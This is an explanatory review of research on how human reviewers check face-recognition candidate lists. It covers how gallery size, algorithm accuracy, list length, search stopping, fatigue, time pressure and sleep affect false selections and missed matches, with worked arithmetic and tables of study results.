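White and colleagues suspected that the software was making the task harder. Their participants made many more errors than those of Bruce and colleagues, who used arrays of ten faces photographed on the same day. The ten-year gap between passport photographs could explain why participants had trouble recognising mates, but it cannot explain the extra false selections on non-mated lists, which contain no earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants more likely made those errors because the software had picked strangers who resembled the applicant.

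An unplanned comparison in the same study is consistent with this. People usually find faces of other ethnic groups harder to match, but participants did slightly better with non-Caucasian applicants (52%) than with Caucasian ones (48%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more faces to search for lookalikes of Caucasian applicants. White and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and the software may also have been worse at judging similarity among non-Caucasian faces.

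Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, varied the size of the pool directly. Their study concerned eyewitnesses, because police sometimes find a suspect through a face search and then ask a witness to pick that suspect out of a lineup. Students at the University of Notre Dame studied photographs of a man, took a one-minute break, and then went through six lineup photographs one at a time. Some lineups left out the man and instead included the stranger whom an algorithm ranked as most similar to him. Students picked that stranger in 8% of lineups when he came from a pool of 500 images, 9% when the pool had 5,000, and 20% when it had 24,000.

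Gallery size may not explain all of the jump at the largest gallery. The researchers ran the 24,000-image lineups only in a second phase, with two of the six target men replaced. Selections of the other five faces also rose, from 32% with the smallest gallery to 42% with the largest. That increase was not statistically significant, but it could mean that students in the second phase were more willing to pick somebody. The students were also working from memory, whereas a reviewer has the probe on the screen.

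Clothier, Michalski and colleagues (2024) tested how the choice of algorithm affects human reviewers in *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* They gave novices candidate lists from older matching software and from newer software based on deep learning. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary of the results, people given lists from the newer, more accurate software correctly selected fewer of the mates that were present and correctly rejected fewer of the lists without one.

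A newer algorithm can make lists harder to review and still help the whole system find more people, because it lists the mate more often. Suppose an agency replaces software that lists the mate in 90% of mated searches with software that lists it in 99.7%, and its reviewers used to select 49% of the mates they saw. The system will find more people than before if reviewers still select more than about 44%. If the closer lookalikes push them below that, it will find fewer people despite the more accurate algorithm. The margin is narrower for an agency whose old software was already good, because the new software has fewer missing mates to add.

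More accurate software probably produces more confusing lists because people and algorithms largely agree about which faces look alike. University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that people who were naturally better at recognising faces agreed with the algorithms at least 15% more often than others did. The strangers an algorithm ranks as most similar are therefore likely to confuse a good reviewer too, though the research also found that algorithms often disagree with one another.

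### Catching an algorithm's false matches

A high threshold has a similar effect to a large gallery, since only the closest lookalikes get past it. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) predicted that false matches from strictly configured modern algorithms would be rare but much harder for people to detect. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested that prediction.

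They used four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy to compare passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people, and looked for pairs of different people with high similarity scores. They sorted these pairs into three bands by *false match rate*, the share of different-person pairs that a given threshold would wrongly accept. The loosest band held pairs that would pass a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 but fail a threshold with a rate of one in 10,000. The strictest band ran from one in 100,000 to one in a million. They took the three highest-scoring pairs for each algorithm from each band.

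Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs of faces chosen with one algorithm. Nine pairs showed different people and three showed the same person. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different". Volunteers did not see the scores or the algorithm's decisions.

| False match rate of the band | Different-person pairs accepted as the same | Sensitivity (d′) |
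|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Volunteers rejected 79% of the false matches in the strictest band, although they accepted more than twice as many there as in the loosest. They were worse at confirming true matches, accepting only 67% of them. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different".

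The criterion also fell, from 0.46 in the loosest band to 0.18 in the strictest. The harder pairs looked more alike, which raised F. Because the three bands share the same same-person pairs, H is fixed, and any rise in F lowers both d′ and c. Edakoth and colleagues read the lower criterion as a less cautious standard for the harder pairs, but the first explanation is simpler, and volunteers saw the pairs in random order and could not tell which band one came from.

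These results don't justify loosening the threshold, because more false matches would then survive review. In a million comparisons between different people, the loosest threshold passes about 1,000 false matches, and a threshold set at one in 100,000 passes about 10. If volunteers accepted 8.5% of the 1,000 and 21% of the 10, about 85 would remain at the loose setting and about 2 at the strict one. Reviewers reject a smaller share at the strict setting because the algorithm has already removed the strangers who are easy to reject.

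The algorithms also differed in how confusing their false matches were. In the strictest band, sensitivity ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm to 1.44 for another, and the share of false matches that volunteers accepted varied nearly twofold. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider this when choosing software. That is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four algorithms is weak. Each algorithm's result in the strictest band rests on three pairs of faces, and some pairs served two algorithms, so the band had only nine different pairs. With 801 volunteers, the study measures very precisely how people respond to those nine pairs, but a different nine might have changed the ranking.

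Edakoth and colleagues note that their task was also pair matching rather than list review, though they expect reviewers of candidate lists to be affected in the same way. Lists from large galleries are probably at least as hard. If a gallery holds a million strangers, about one will score above a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million, and about eight will score above a threshold with a rate of eight in a million. The strangers on an eight-candidate list therefore come from roughly the strictest band in the experiment or beyond it, and the reviewer has to reject every one.

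## What changes when the list gets longer?

Many systems in use return far more than eight faces. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian police system that always returns 50 candidates from a database of more than 10 million images. The operator is supposed to look at all 50 before deciding. Argueta and colleagues recount a Michigan case in which a state police examiner picked the ninth face from a list of 243. The face belonged to Robert Williams, and police arrested him, but he was the wrong man.

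### Lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces

In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested how the length of the list affects the people who review it. Novices took part in the first experiment and experienced reviewers in the second. According to Argueta and colleagues, the experienced reviewers were face examiners employed by the Australian government, and they reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces.

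Long lists of 100 faces made both groups less accurate. Participants chose the matching face less often and the wrong person more often. They also took longer and felt less confident. The effect was large but varied with the operational context, so each extra face does not reduce accuracy by a fixed amount. Experience with the task did not prevent the effect.

Even a small drop in reviewer accuracy can cancel the benefit of a longer list. In NIST's 2010 trial, the best algorithm put 95.3% of mates in the top 10 and 97.1% in the top 100. A reviewer who selects 50% of the mates on lists of 10 but only 49% of those on lists of 100 would find no more mates with the longer lists.

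The experiments in the 2018 article may have been run years before it was published. Heyer was a doctoral student at the University of Adelaide from 2009 to 2013, and the university lists a 2011 conference talk by Heyer and Semmler on candidate list size. If the article reports the work behind that talk, its candidate lists came from software that predates deep learning, and the size of the effect may be different with current algorithms.

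### Quick finds and slow guesses

Heyer and colleagues also looked at how long people took to answer. Accurate answers came quickly. When participants searched the list without finding the person, they guessed, often wrongly.

Reviewers are faster and more accurate when the mate closely resembles the probe, and a poor photograph slows them down and causes more errors, so the difference in speed does not mean that they would do better if they hurried. Some of that difference would also appear if nobody guessed, because a reviewer who stops on finding the mate reads about half of a shuffled list on average, while one who finds nobody may read all of it.

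A reviewer who fails to find the mate may guess and select the wrong person. Suppose the mate is always on the list, and a reviewer spots it on 70% of short lists and 40% of long ones, but picks somebody anyway after 40% of failed searches. The reviewer then picks a stranger on about 11% of short lists and 24% of long ones, even though the tendency to guess after a failed search is the same for both.

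Searching a non-mated list never turns up the right person, so this reviewer picks a stranger 40% of the time, however long the list is. A longer list raises that figure only if it makes the reviewer more willing to guess, perhaps because it contains a more tempting lookalike or because the reviewer is reluctant to end a long search without choosing anyone.

A longer list could reduce accuracy because each extra stranger is another chance to pick the wrong person. Reviewers may also compare each face less carefully when there are many, which would cause misses throughout the list, or stop before they reach the mate, which would cause misses mostly towards the end.

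### More chances to pick the wrong person

Suppose that a reviewer has the same chance, *f*, of wrongly accepting each stranger, and that the decisions are independent. The chance of rejecting one stranger is 1 − f, and the chance of rejecting all L strangers on a non-mated list is (1 − f) multiplied by itself L times. So

chance of at least one false selection = 1 − (1 − f)ᴸ

| Chance of accepting each stranger | 8 candidates | 50 candidates | 100 candidates |
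|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 8% | 40% | 63% |
| 9% | 53% | 99% | almost 100% |

A reviewer who correctly rejects 99% of strangers will still wrongly select at least one on most lists of 100. On lists as long as the one in the Williams case, this would happen 91% of the time.

The bottom row is for the Australian passport reviewers, who picked a stranger on an estimated 53% of non-mated lists of eight. That is about a 9% chance of a wrong pick for each face. At that rate, they would pick somebody on almost every list of 50.

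The same arithmetic can reduce correct selections. Suppose a reviewer works down from the top, stops at the first convincing face and would always recognise the mate. If the mate is at rank 50, the reviewer must first reject 49 strangers. With a 1% chance of wrongly selecting each stranger, the reviewer reaches the mate only 61% of the time. A mate at rank 1 is not affected, so the loss affects the mates that a longer list adds.

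False selections rise more slowly than the formula predicts. In *Familiarity facilitates feature-based face processing*, people searched small groups of faces that did not include the target. They were wrong on 2.1% of trials with two faces, 2.5% with four and 4.2% with six. The two-face result implies a risk of about 1% per face, so the formula predicts 4.1% with four faces and 6.1% with six.

The formula is even less accurate when it starts from decisions about single pairs. Naser and colleagues cite experiments in which people wrongly accepted 15% of different-person pairs. From that rate, the formula predicts that people would wrongly pick someone from an array of ten strangers 80% of the time, but they did so 37% of the time. In an earlier set of experiments by the same researchers, the rate was 22% for pairs and 23% for arrays of ten. So it's unsafe to scale up an error rate from a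 pair test to a candidate list.

One reason is that decisions about the faces on a list are not independent. A cautious reviewer is cautious about all of them, and a blurred probe affects every comparison. If half of the reviewers never accept a stranger and the other half accept 2%, the average is 1% per face, but the group makes false selections on 43% of lists of 100, rather than the 63% expected if every decision were independent. Reviewers can also compare candidates with one another, and a face that would pass on its own may look unconvincing beside a better one.

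The layout of the list seems to matter as well. Naser and colleagues had 180 untrained people study a face for five seconds and then look for it in lists of 50 faces, shown in a grid, four at a time, or one at a time. When the target was absent, people made fewer false selections with the grid, although the list was just as long. Seeing the faces one by one may prompt a separate decision about each, which is closer to the formula's assumption. The participants worked partly from memory, though they could display the target beside any candidate.

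The risk of accepting a wrong face also falls further down the list, because lower-ranked candidates look less like the probe. The pair experiment by Edakoth and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how quickly it falls. Volunteers accepted 21% of the wrong faces that were about as similar to the probe as the top-ranked stranger would be in a gallery of a million. They accepted about 10% of those comparable to the stranger at rank 10, and 8.5% of those comparable to the stranger at rank 100.

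By this estimate, the risk halves between rank 1 and rank 10 and then barely falls further by rank 100, though each figure is based on only a handful of face pairs. Lookalikes also appear further down the list when the gallery is larger. If the 10 million images in the Italian database all showed different people, the stranger at rank 50 would be about as similar to the probe as the one at rank 5 in a gallery of one million.

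### Less care for each face

A reviewer with 100 candidates may only glance at faces that they would have compared properly on a list of ten. A longer list also contains more strangers who could be confused with the target. *Search templates that incorporate within-face variation improve visual search for faces* (Dunn, Kemp and White, 2018) reports an experiment that helps to separate the two effects.

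In one experiment, 26 students saw either four photographs of a celebrity or an average of 19 photographs, then had to find a new photograph of that person among 5, 10 or 20 faces. The target was always present. The other faces were not chosen for their resemblance to the target, and some were of the opposite sex, so the larger arrays contained more strangers but not closer lookalikes.

| Faces in the array | Correct selections | Time for a correct selection |
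|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 2.4 seconds |
| 10 | 76% | 3.5 seconds |
| 20 | 61% | 5.0 seconds |

Half of the celebrities were internationally famous, and the Australian students recognised many of them. The other half were Dutch, and none of the students knew them. For people the students didn't know, the reported results imply that accuracy fell from about 79% with five faces to about 45% with twenty.

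Some of this fall would occur even if students compared every face with equal care, because there are more strangers to mistake for the target. Suppose each face's apparent resemblance varies along a bell curve, the target's is higher on average, and the student picks the face that seems most similar. With a sensitivity (d′) of 2, this model gives 79% correct with five faces and 56% with twenty. The students scored only about 45%. They may have compared faces less carefully in the larger arrays, or picked one before looking at them all.

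The response times fit either explanation. Going from 5 faces to 10 added 0.22 seconds per extra face, but going from 10 to 20 added only 0.15. But these times cover only correct answers, which in a large array may come disproportionately from trials in which the student happened to look at the target early.

Dunn and colleagues conclude that people can process only one face at a time, so they have to search for a face serially. A reviewer therefore can't take in a page of 50 candidates at a glance. Time limits can also force reviewers to compare faces hurriedly. Naser and colleagues allowed at most three and a half minutes per list, or 4.2 seconds per face, including any side-by-side comparison.

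### Giving up before the end

Psychologists have long studied how people decide to stop looking for something that may not be there. In a typical experiment, a participant looks for one shape among many others and reports whether it is present. Finding the shape ends the search, but a participant who doesn't find it has to decide when to stop looking.

People don't reliably check every item before deciding that a target is absent. Wolfe, Hong and colleagues (2025) note in *Mixing it up* that this is true even when people probably examine items one after another, as when they look for a letter T among Ls. Researchers explain this with a *quitting threshold*, the point at which a person gives up on an unsuccessful search.

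Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, describe the most influential account of how viewers decide to stop searching, which Chun and Wolfe proposed in 1996. The viewer takes in the whole display and gives each item a priority, based partly on how much it resembles the target. The viewer then inspects items one at a time, starting with the highest priority, and gives up when the remaining items fall below a cutoff. After each correct "absent" answer, the viewer raises the cutoff a little and checks fewer items next time. After a miss, the viewer lowers it and checks more. In a later version, *Guided Search 6* (Wolfe, 2021), a signal replaces the cutoff. It builds up during the search, and the search ends when it reaches a threshold.

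In a face search, software does the first step by sorting the gallery by resemblance to the probe. The reviewer's quitting threshold would then be the rank at which they stop looking, or at least stop looking carefully. But the learning process depends on finding out about misses, and reviewers rarely do, so a reviewer who gave up too early would have no reason to go further down the next list.

Without feedback, people appear to decide when to give up a search based on how long their successful searches take. Becker and colleagues had 38 students look for a C with a gap at the top among 24 small Cs, and never told them whether they were right. The researchers used an eye tracker to add the target near where a student was looking, after either two or four seconds. In the block with quicker finds, students gave up about 0.65 seconds sooner when there was no target. Across the study, quicker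 finds led people to inspect fewer items before they gave up.

That is a small change for a search lasting about ten seconds, but it suggests that good ranking may lead reviewers to stop sooner on other lists. If they find nearly all mates at the top, they may learn to expect them there. The students also missed about 30% of the targets, even though each had appeared close to where they were looking. A record that a reviewer opened every candidate would not prove that they had compared each one properly.

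The time it takes to find easy targets can be a poor guide to how long people need to search for hard ones. *How did I miss that?* mixed specific objects, which people found quickly, with members of broader categories, which took longer. Participants tended to stop looking for the harder targets too soon and missed a relatively high proportion of them. On a candidate list, a ten-year-old photograph at rank 40 is a harder target than a recent portrait at rank 1.

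People can also give up after searching a smaller share of a longer list. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* discusses an experiment in which people apparently gave up on larger displays before they found the target, so their response times rose less than searching the extra items would have required. Error rates stayed stable when the task guaranteed a target and asked people to locate or identify it, but reviewers of face search results have no guarantee that the list contains a match.

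People do adjust to the task, though. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, easy and hard searches were mixed at random, and participants still spent a suitable amount of time on each. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people start with a reasonable idea of how long a search should take, learned over a lifetime of searching, and that recent trials only fine-tune it. This fits the longer response times that Heyer and colleagues found on long lists. Reviewers evidently don't stop after a fixed number of faces, but the longer times don't show that they reach the end of the list.

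People also don't always adjust their search time well. Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues (2023) had people look for a tilted line in a grid of 352 positions, and found no relationship between how much extra time participants spent and how much that time improved their accuracy. The title of their abstract, *Excessive Searching in Visual Search*, refers to searching for too long, the opposite of giving up early. A reviewer might likewise spend minutes on a hopeless list and too little time on one where a closer look would have found the matching face.

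A reviewer who wrongly selects a lookalike at rank 3 may also stop there and never reach the mate at rank 9. Radiologists use the term *satisfaction of search* for a similar error, missing a second abnormality after finding a first. *Satisfaction of search* (2026) reports evidence that people inspecting images end the search early after a first find.

These experiments mostly used simple shapes and searches that lasted seconds. A candidate list has a visible end, and an agency can require staff to reach it, so instead of quitting, reviewers may keep scrolling after they have stopped really comparing the faces.

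Early stopping alone cannot explain what Heyer and colleagues found, because a reviewer who stops early sees fewer strangers and should make fewer false selections, not more. The extra strangers, or guessing after a failed search, must account for at least part of the effect. To find out how much early stopping contributes, researchers would have to place mates at known ranks and record which faces reviewers looked at, how long they looked at each, and whether they selected the mate.

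No published study appears to have measured reviewers' accuracy on long lists over a full working day, with true matches as rare as they are in a passport office. Their accuracy at rank 40, for example, is therefore unknown, both at the start of a shift and after hours of work.

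## What does fatigue do to face matching?

When people say a passport reviewer is fatigued, they may mean that the reviewer has been comparing faces for hours, slept badly, is bored, or is rushing to clear a queue. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. A *time-on-task decline* is a fall in performance as a session goes on, even in someone who arrived well rested. Sleep loss can affect performance on the first face of the day as much as on the last. Boredom comes from monotonous work, and time pressure can make even a well-rested, interested reviewer careless.

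Psychologists have tested how face matching varies with session length, poor sleep and time pressure. They discuss boredom mainly as a possible reason why performance declines during a session. Most of the evidence comes from students judging pairs of photographs, a simpler task than reviewing a candidate list.

### A thousand pairs in one session

In *The effect of feedback on face matching accuracy*, Alenezi and Bindemann (2013) had 25 students judge whether pairs of faces showed the same person, as half of them did. Each student went through the same 200 pairs five times, making 1,000 judgments at their own pace, and was never told whether they were right. To make the task hard, the researchers cropped the photographs to the eyes, nose and mouth, and paired a front view with a side view.

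In the first 40 trials, the students judged 67% of same-person pairs and 65% of different-person pairs correctly. In the last 40, they judged 72% of same-person pairs correctly but 41% of different-person pairs, so they mistook most of the different-person pairs for the same person.

Those percentages come from a preprint. *Face matching in a long task* (Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues, 2015) reports higher figures for the same experiment, both for overall accuracy and for final accuracy on different-person pairs (51%). In both papers, accuracy on these pairs kept falling, with no sign of levelling off.

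The preprint's averages imply that sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.8 to 0.4, while the criterion (c) went from about zero to −0.4. A negative c means a tendency to answer "same person".

The decline starts well before the thousandth pair. In one of Alenezi and Bindemann's shorter experiments, with 280 trials, students' accuracy on different-person pairs fell from 77% in the first 40 trials to 66% in the last 40. The last 40 trials used new faces, so repeated exposure to the same photographs can't fully explain the drop.

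### Breaks and a change of room

Britain's Border Force suggested two simple remedies, which Alenezi and colleagues tested on the same 1,000-trial task. In the first experiment, 25 students had to stop for five minutes after every 200 pairs, with magazines to read. They worked faster as the session went on, so by the end they were resting for about one minute in every three.

The breaks did not stop the decline. Students judged 73% of different-person pairs correctly around the first break and 60% around the fourth. Their accuracy on same-person pairs stayed at about 85%. Sensitivity fell from 1.89 to 1.58, and the criterion from −0.23 to −0.46. Students did no better just after a break than just before it, and no better overall than the earlier group, who had no enforced breaks.

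In the second experiment, another 25 students moved to a different testing booth after every 200 pairs. Between the first move and the fourth, accuracy fell from 72% to 64% on different-person pairs and rose from 81% to 87% on same-person pairs. Students became more biased towards answering "same" (the criterion fell from −0.20 to −0.44), but their ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The bias was stronger just after a move than just before it, whereas a refreshing change should have weakened it.

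Moving may have helped a little. Overall accuracy held up better among students who moved than among those who stayed in one place, but the groups did not differ reliably at any of the four moves. With only 25 people per group, either experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The booths also looked much alike, which makes the experiment a weak test of variety. Alenezi and colleagues chose similar booths because desks at passport control look alike too.

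Alenezi and colleagues suggest that students lost the ability to tell different faces apart. The students may instead have stopped looking properly at some pairs and answered "same". If they did this on 17% of trials and were otherwise as accurate as around the first break, they would score 60% on different-person pairs and 87% on same-person pairs. Around the fourth break, they scored 60% and 86%. They also answered faster, in 2.2 seconds on average compared with 3.5 around the first break. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research on sustained attention, Klein and Feltmate (2025) warn that lapses and guesses can look like a loss of sensitivity.

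Lapses probably aren't the whole explanation, though. In the experiment with room changes, accuracy on same-person pairs rose by more than occasional careless answers would produce. A general shift in criterion fits those results better.

### Feedback after each answer

Feedback was more promising than rest. In three of their experiments, Alenezi and Bindemann had 50 students judge 280 pairs of faces in seven blocks. Half saw "Good job!" or "Incorrect response" after each answer in the second, third and fourth blocks.

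In the first experiment, which used easy front-view pairs, both groups began at about 90% accuracy. Students without feedback then got worse at different-person pairs, while those given feedback stayed near their starting level, even after the feedback stopped and with new faces. Both groups sped up by similar amounts, so speed alone cannot explain the decline.

The next two experiments gave less clear results. The second showed only the eyes, nose and mouth, which was meant to make the task harder but did not. The third did make it harder, by pairing front views with side views. Students who received feedback were more accurate overall in the second experiment and less inclined to answer "same" in the third. But neither experiment reliably showed that feedback affected how performance changed over the session. The evidence that feedback prevents the decline therefore comes mainly from the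 first experiment.

Telling students their percentage score at the end of a block did not help. Alenezi and Bindemann thought a combined score might hide the problem, because gains on same-person pairs offset losses on different-person pairs. They then gave separate scores for the two kinds of pair, but that did not help either.

Feedback also never raised accuracy above its starting level in these experiments, but in *Feedback training for facial image comparison* (2014), participants who received feedback after each answer improved. The benefit carried over to new faces for people who had scored poorly on an initial test. Feedback may therefore help weak matchers improve while only keeping better ones from getting worse.

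A passport office rarely learns the right answers in real cases, so Alenezi and Bindemann suggest mixing in cases with known answers, much as some airports insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans.

### Working against the clock

Time pressure and time on task are easy to confuse because a queue often builds up during a shift. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) separated them in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*. A bar showed the student participants how much of the queue remained, and a dial showed whether they were on schedule. They could spend longer on a difficult pair and make up the time later.

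In the first experiment, 40 students judged 200 pairs of faces, half of which showed different people. The average time allowed per pair fell from ten seconds to two for half of the students and rose from two to ten for the rest. Accuracy was 87% at ten seconds and 84% at two in the first group, and 90% at ten seconds and 83% at two in the second. Sensitivity was lower under the tightest limits. By the last block, both groups also leaned towards answering "same", even though one had two seconds per pair and the other had ten, so this bias came from the length of the session rather than the time limit.

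A second experiment kept the time limit constant for each of 60 students. Accuracy was about 85% with a limit of two or four seconds, and 75% with one second. The drift towards answering "same" appeared at two and four seconds but not at one, perhaps because the general drop in performance hid it.

Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, made the task more like a border check. They paired a new portrait with a student identity photograph taken at least three months earlier. Only 15 of the 200 pairs showed different people, and no face appeared twice. The 80 students were worse at telling matches from mismatches (sensitivity) with four or two seconds per pair than with ten, but their bias towards answering "same" or "different" (criterion) did not differ reliably.

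By contrast, the criterion shifted over the session toward answering "same person", while sensitivity did not change reliably. Accuracy on different-person pairs fell from 74% in the first block to 53% in the fifth, while accuracy on same-person pairs rose from 66% to 81%. Because so few pairs showed different people, overall accuracy rose from about 67% to 79%. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the students were improving, even though they were missing more impostors.

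Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, with 60 students and time limits of two to eight seconds, mostly agreed with the first. Sensitivity was lower at four seconds than at six, but this time the criterion also moved towards "same". The drift over the session appeared again. Accuracy on different-person pairs fell from 63% to 54%, but each block had only four such pairs, so the fall could be due to chance.

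| Experiment | Trials | Different-person pairs correct, early → late | Same-person pairs correct, early → late | Sensitivity over the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alenezi and Bindemann, no breaks | 1,000 | 65% → 41% | 67% → 72% | Fell |
| Alenezi and colleagues, rest breaks | 1,000 | 73% → 60% | 84% → 86% | Fell |
| Alenezi and colleagues, room changes | 1,000 | 72% → 64% | 81% → 87% | No reliable change |
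| Fysh and Bindemann, first experiment | 200 | 74% → 53% | 66% → 81% | No reliable change |
| Fysh and Bindemann, second experiment | 200 | 63% → 54% | 67% → 76% | No reliable change |

In all five experiments, people became more biased towards answering "same". The evidence that people get worse at telling faces apart during a session is weaker, and comes from the two longest experiments in which students stayed in one place.

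In Fysh and Bindemann's study, time pressure made students worse at face matching, adding about 5 to 7 percentage points of error. The passage of time mostly changed the kind of error they made, as they missed more impostors but wrongly rejected fewer true matches. Fysh and Bindemann's conclusion that the passage of time does more harm than time pressure is right if harm means missing impostors.

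Removing a deadline would not necessarily slow people down. Students allowed eight seconds per pair used only about three. The Australian passport experiment allowed about two seconds per face. That would count as severe time pressure here, but a reviewer working through a list doesn't have to study a new probe for every comparison.

### Poor sleep and tired experts

In *Perceptual impairment in face identification with poor sleep*, Beattie, Walsh and colleagues (2016) gave the 40-pair Glasgow test to 102 visitors at a science centre. A questionnaire suggested that 25 of them had insomnia. These 25 more often mistook different people for the same person than the other visitors, but were about as accurate on same-person pairs. The researchers did not report sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c), but this pattern implies lower sensitivity and a bias towards answering "same".

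Their second experiment used sleep diaries to compare 25 people who had slept no more than 6.5 hours on each of the previous three nights with 25 who had slept at least seven. The short sleepers averaged 5.2 hours and the others 8.0. This time, the short sleepers' extra errors were mainly on same-person pairs. They also did slightly worse on different-person pairs, though not reliably. This pattern looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a change of criterion.

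Neither experiment shows that lack of sleep caused the errors. People with insomnia are more likely to be anxious or depressed, for example, and that might affect face matching too. Researchers would have to restrict people's sleep to find out.

The poor sleepers were no less confident than the others. People with insomnia were more confident in their wrong answers than normal sleepers were in theirs. If an office relies on tired reviewers to ask for a second opinion, they may therefore ask too rarely.

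The closest evidence from experts comes from fingerprint examination. In *The impact of fatigue on latent print examinations*, Busey of Indiana University and colleagues (2015) tested examiners and tracked their eye movements before and after a tiring series of comparisons. Afterwards, the examiners performed worse and ended their examinations sooner. If face reviewers do the same, fatigue would most affect their review of the candidates at the bottom of a long list. However, this is an inference from a different task, in which an expert studies a pair of prints in great detail.

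### Why does performance decline?

Psychologists have studied how fatigue affects many monotonous tasks since 1948, when Norman Mackworth reported on people watching for occasional brief signals. Klein and Feltmate recount that his participants missed more signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback reduced or removed the decline in performance, but urging people to pay special attention did not.

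One explanation is that attention draws on a limited resource, which runs down with use and recovers with rest. Another is that the work is too dull to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists this tendency, along with stress and motivation, among the reasons some people's performance declines more than others'.

Kurzban and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, offer an alternative to the idea that mental work depletes a resource. They propose that the feeling of effort is the conscious experience of giving up the benefits of using the same mental abilities for something else. On this account, comparing the five-hundredth pair of faces would feel hard because other activities seem more worthwhile, and that feeling would push the reviewer to do less of it. *When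 do we experience effort?* disputes this explanation of the feeling. Even if the explanation is wrong, people could still work less hard when they have better alternatives, as the cost-benefit models in *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* propose.

The explanations lead to different expectations about what would help:

| Explanation | Breaks | Variety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resource runs down | Should help, if they are long enough | Helps if the new task uses a different resource | Cannot replace what has run out |
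| The work is too dull | Help by interrupting the monotony | Should help most | Helps if it makes the work more engaging |
| Other activities would pay better | Help if people use them to do what they would rather be doing | Helps if the new task seems more worthwhile | Should help most |

The failure of the five-minute breaks counts against the simplest version of the resource theory. A defender could reply that the breaks were too short, since Mackworth's participants had half an hour, or that reading a magazine also tires the eyes. The success of feedback in the first 2013 experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a message after each answer provides no rest.

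Feedback fits the other two explanations about equally well, because it might make the task less dull or make a correct answer feel more worthwhile. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who received feedback during an 18-minute attention task also showed a much smaller decline in sensitivity, so the effect isn't limited to faces. The result of changing rooms gives the boredom theory little support, but the students kept doing the same task in a similar booth.

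The students' behaviour is consistent with Kurzban's view. They received a small fee or course credit, and they answered faster, which let them leave sooner. But none of the face experiments varied the payment or gave students something better to do, so none tested the theory's main prediction. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a related argument that much of the decline in such tasks occurs because motivation and effort change how willing people are to report a target, not because perception gets worse. The face experiments partly support this, since the criterion moved more consistently than sensitivity.

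Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case. It is also unclear why people matching faces drift towards "same" rather than "different". One idea from the vigilance literature is that people expect too many targets at first, then gradually come to report them about as often as they occur. This fits Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment, where the share of pairs that students called "different" fell from about 37% to 22%, closer to the true 7.5%. But it does not fit the experiments with 1,000 trials, where half of the pairs were different and students began with a fairly even balance of answers, then moved away from it.

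Perhaps people answer "same" when they haven't found a difference. In the rest-break experiment, correct "different" answers took longer than correct "same" answers, about 3.1 seconds versus 2.5 seconds. If so, people who cut their comparisons short would overlook more differences. This can't be the full explanation either, because students who received feedback also sped up but did not drift.

### From pairs to lists

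A border officer who answers "same person" lets the traveller through, so an officer who drifts towards that answer stops fewer impostors and delays fewer honest travellers. On a candidate list, "same person" means selecting somebody, so the same drift would lead to more false selections and fewer reviewer misses.

Even a small drift could matter on a long list. If a reviewer accepts 50% of mates and 1% of strangers, and their criterion falls by 0.24, as it did in the experiment with room changes, they will accept 59% of mates and 1.8% of strangers, assuming sensitivity stays the same. The chance of a false selection on a non-mated list then rises from 8% to 14% with eight candidates, and from 40% to about 60% with fifty, according to the formula for independent decisions, which tends to overstate the risk on long lists.

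But a tired list reviewer might drift the other way, toward answering that nobody matches. Students judging pairs had to press one of two keys, and neither answer saved them any work. A list reviewer can finish at once by answering that nobody matches, which is also nearly always correct when mates are rare. If people drift because they stop comparing carefully and fall back on a convenient answer, tired reviewers will miss more mates and select fewer strangers, but if different faces start to look alike to them, they will select more strangers. Experiments on pairs can't distinguish these explanations, since both lead to more "same" answers.

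The type of error that fatigue increases affects whether a passport office would notice. If tired reviewers made more false selections, they would send more honest applicants to the specialists, whose workload would grow through the afternoon. The specialists would instead receive fewer cases in the afternoon if reviewers missed more matches, and the office could detect those misses only by inserting test lists with known answers.

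## What do rare finds and rewards do to accuracy?

Even an alert reviewer can answer "no match" too readily, because that answer is nearly always right and looking carefully at the last few faces rarely reveals a match. So it matters what reviewers get for the effort. Finding a fraudster is satisfying in itself, and an employer may also pay or praise people for accuracy. Every job also has *pay-offs*, the good and bad consequences of each answer, such as meeting an hourly target for lists cleared, being blamed for a missed fraud, or pleasing a detective who wanted a name.

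### How seldom a reviewer finds anyone

White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 60 lists a day and selects half of the mates will find one about every 13 working days, or about 16 a year. Between finds, the reviewer will check about 800 lists containing about 6,400 faces.

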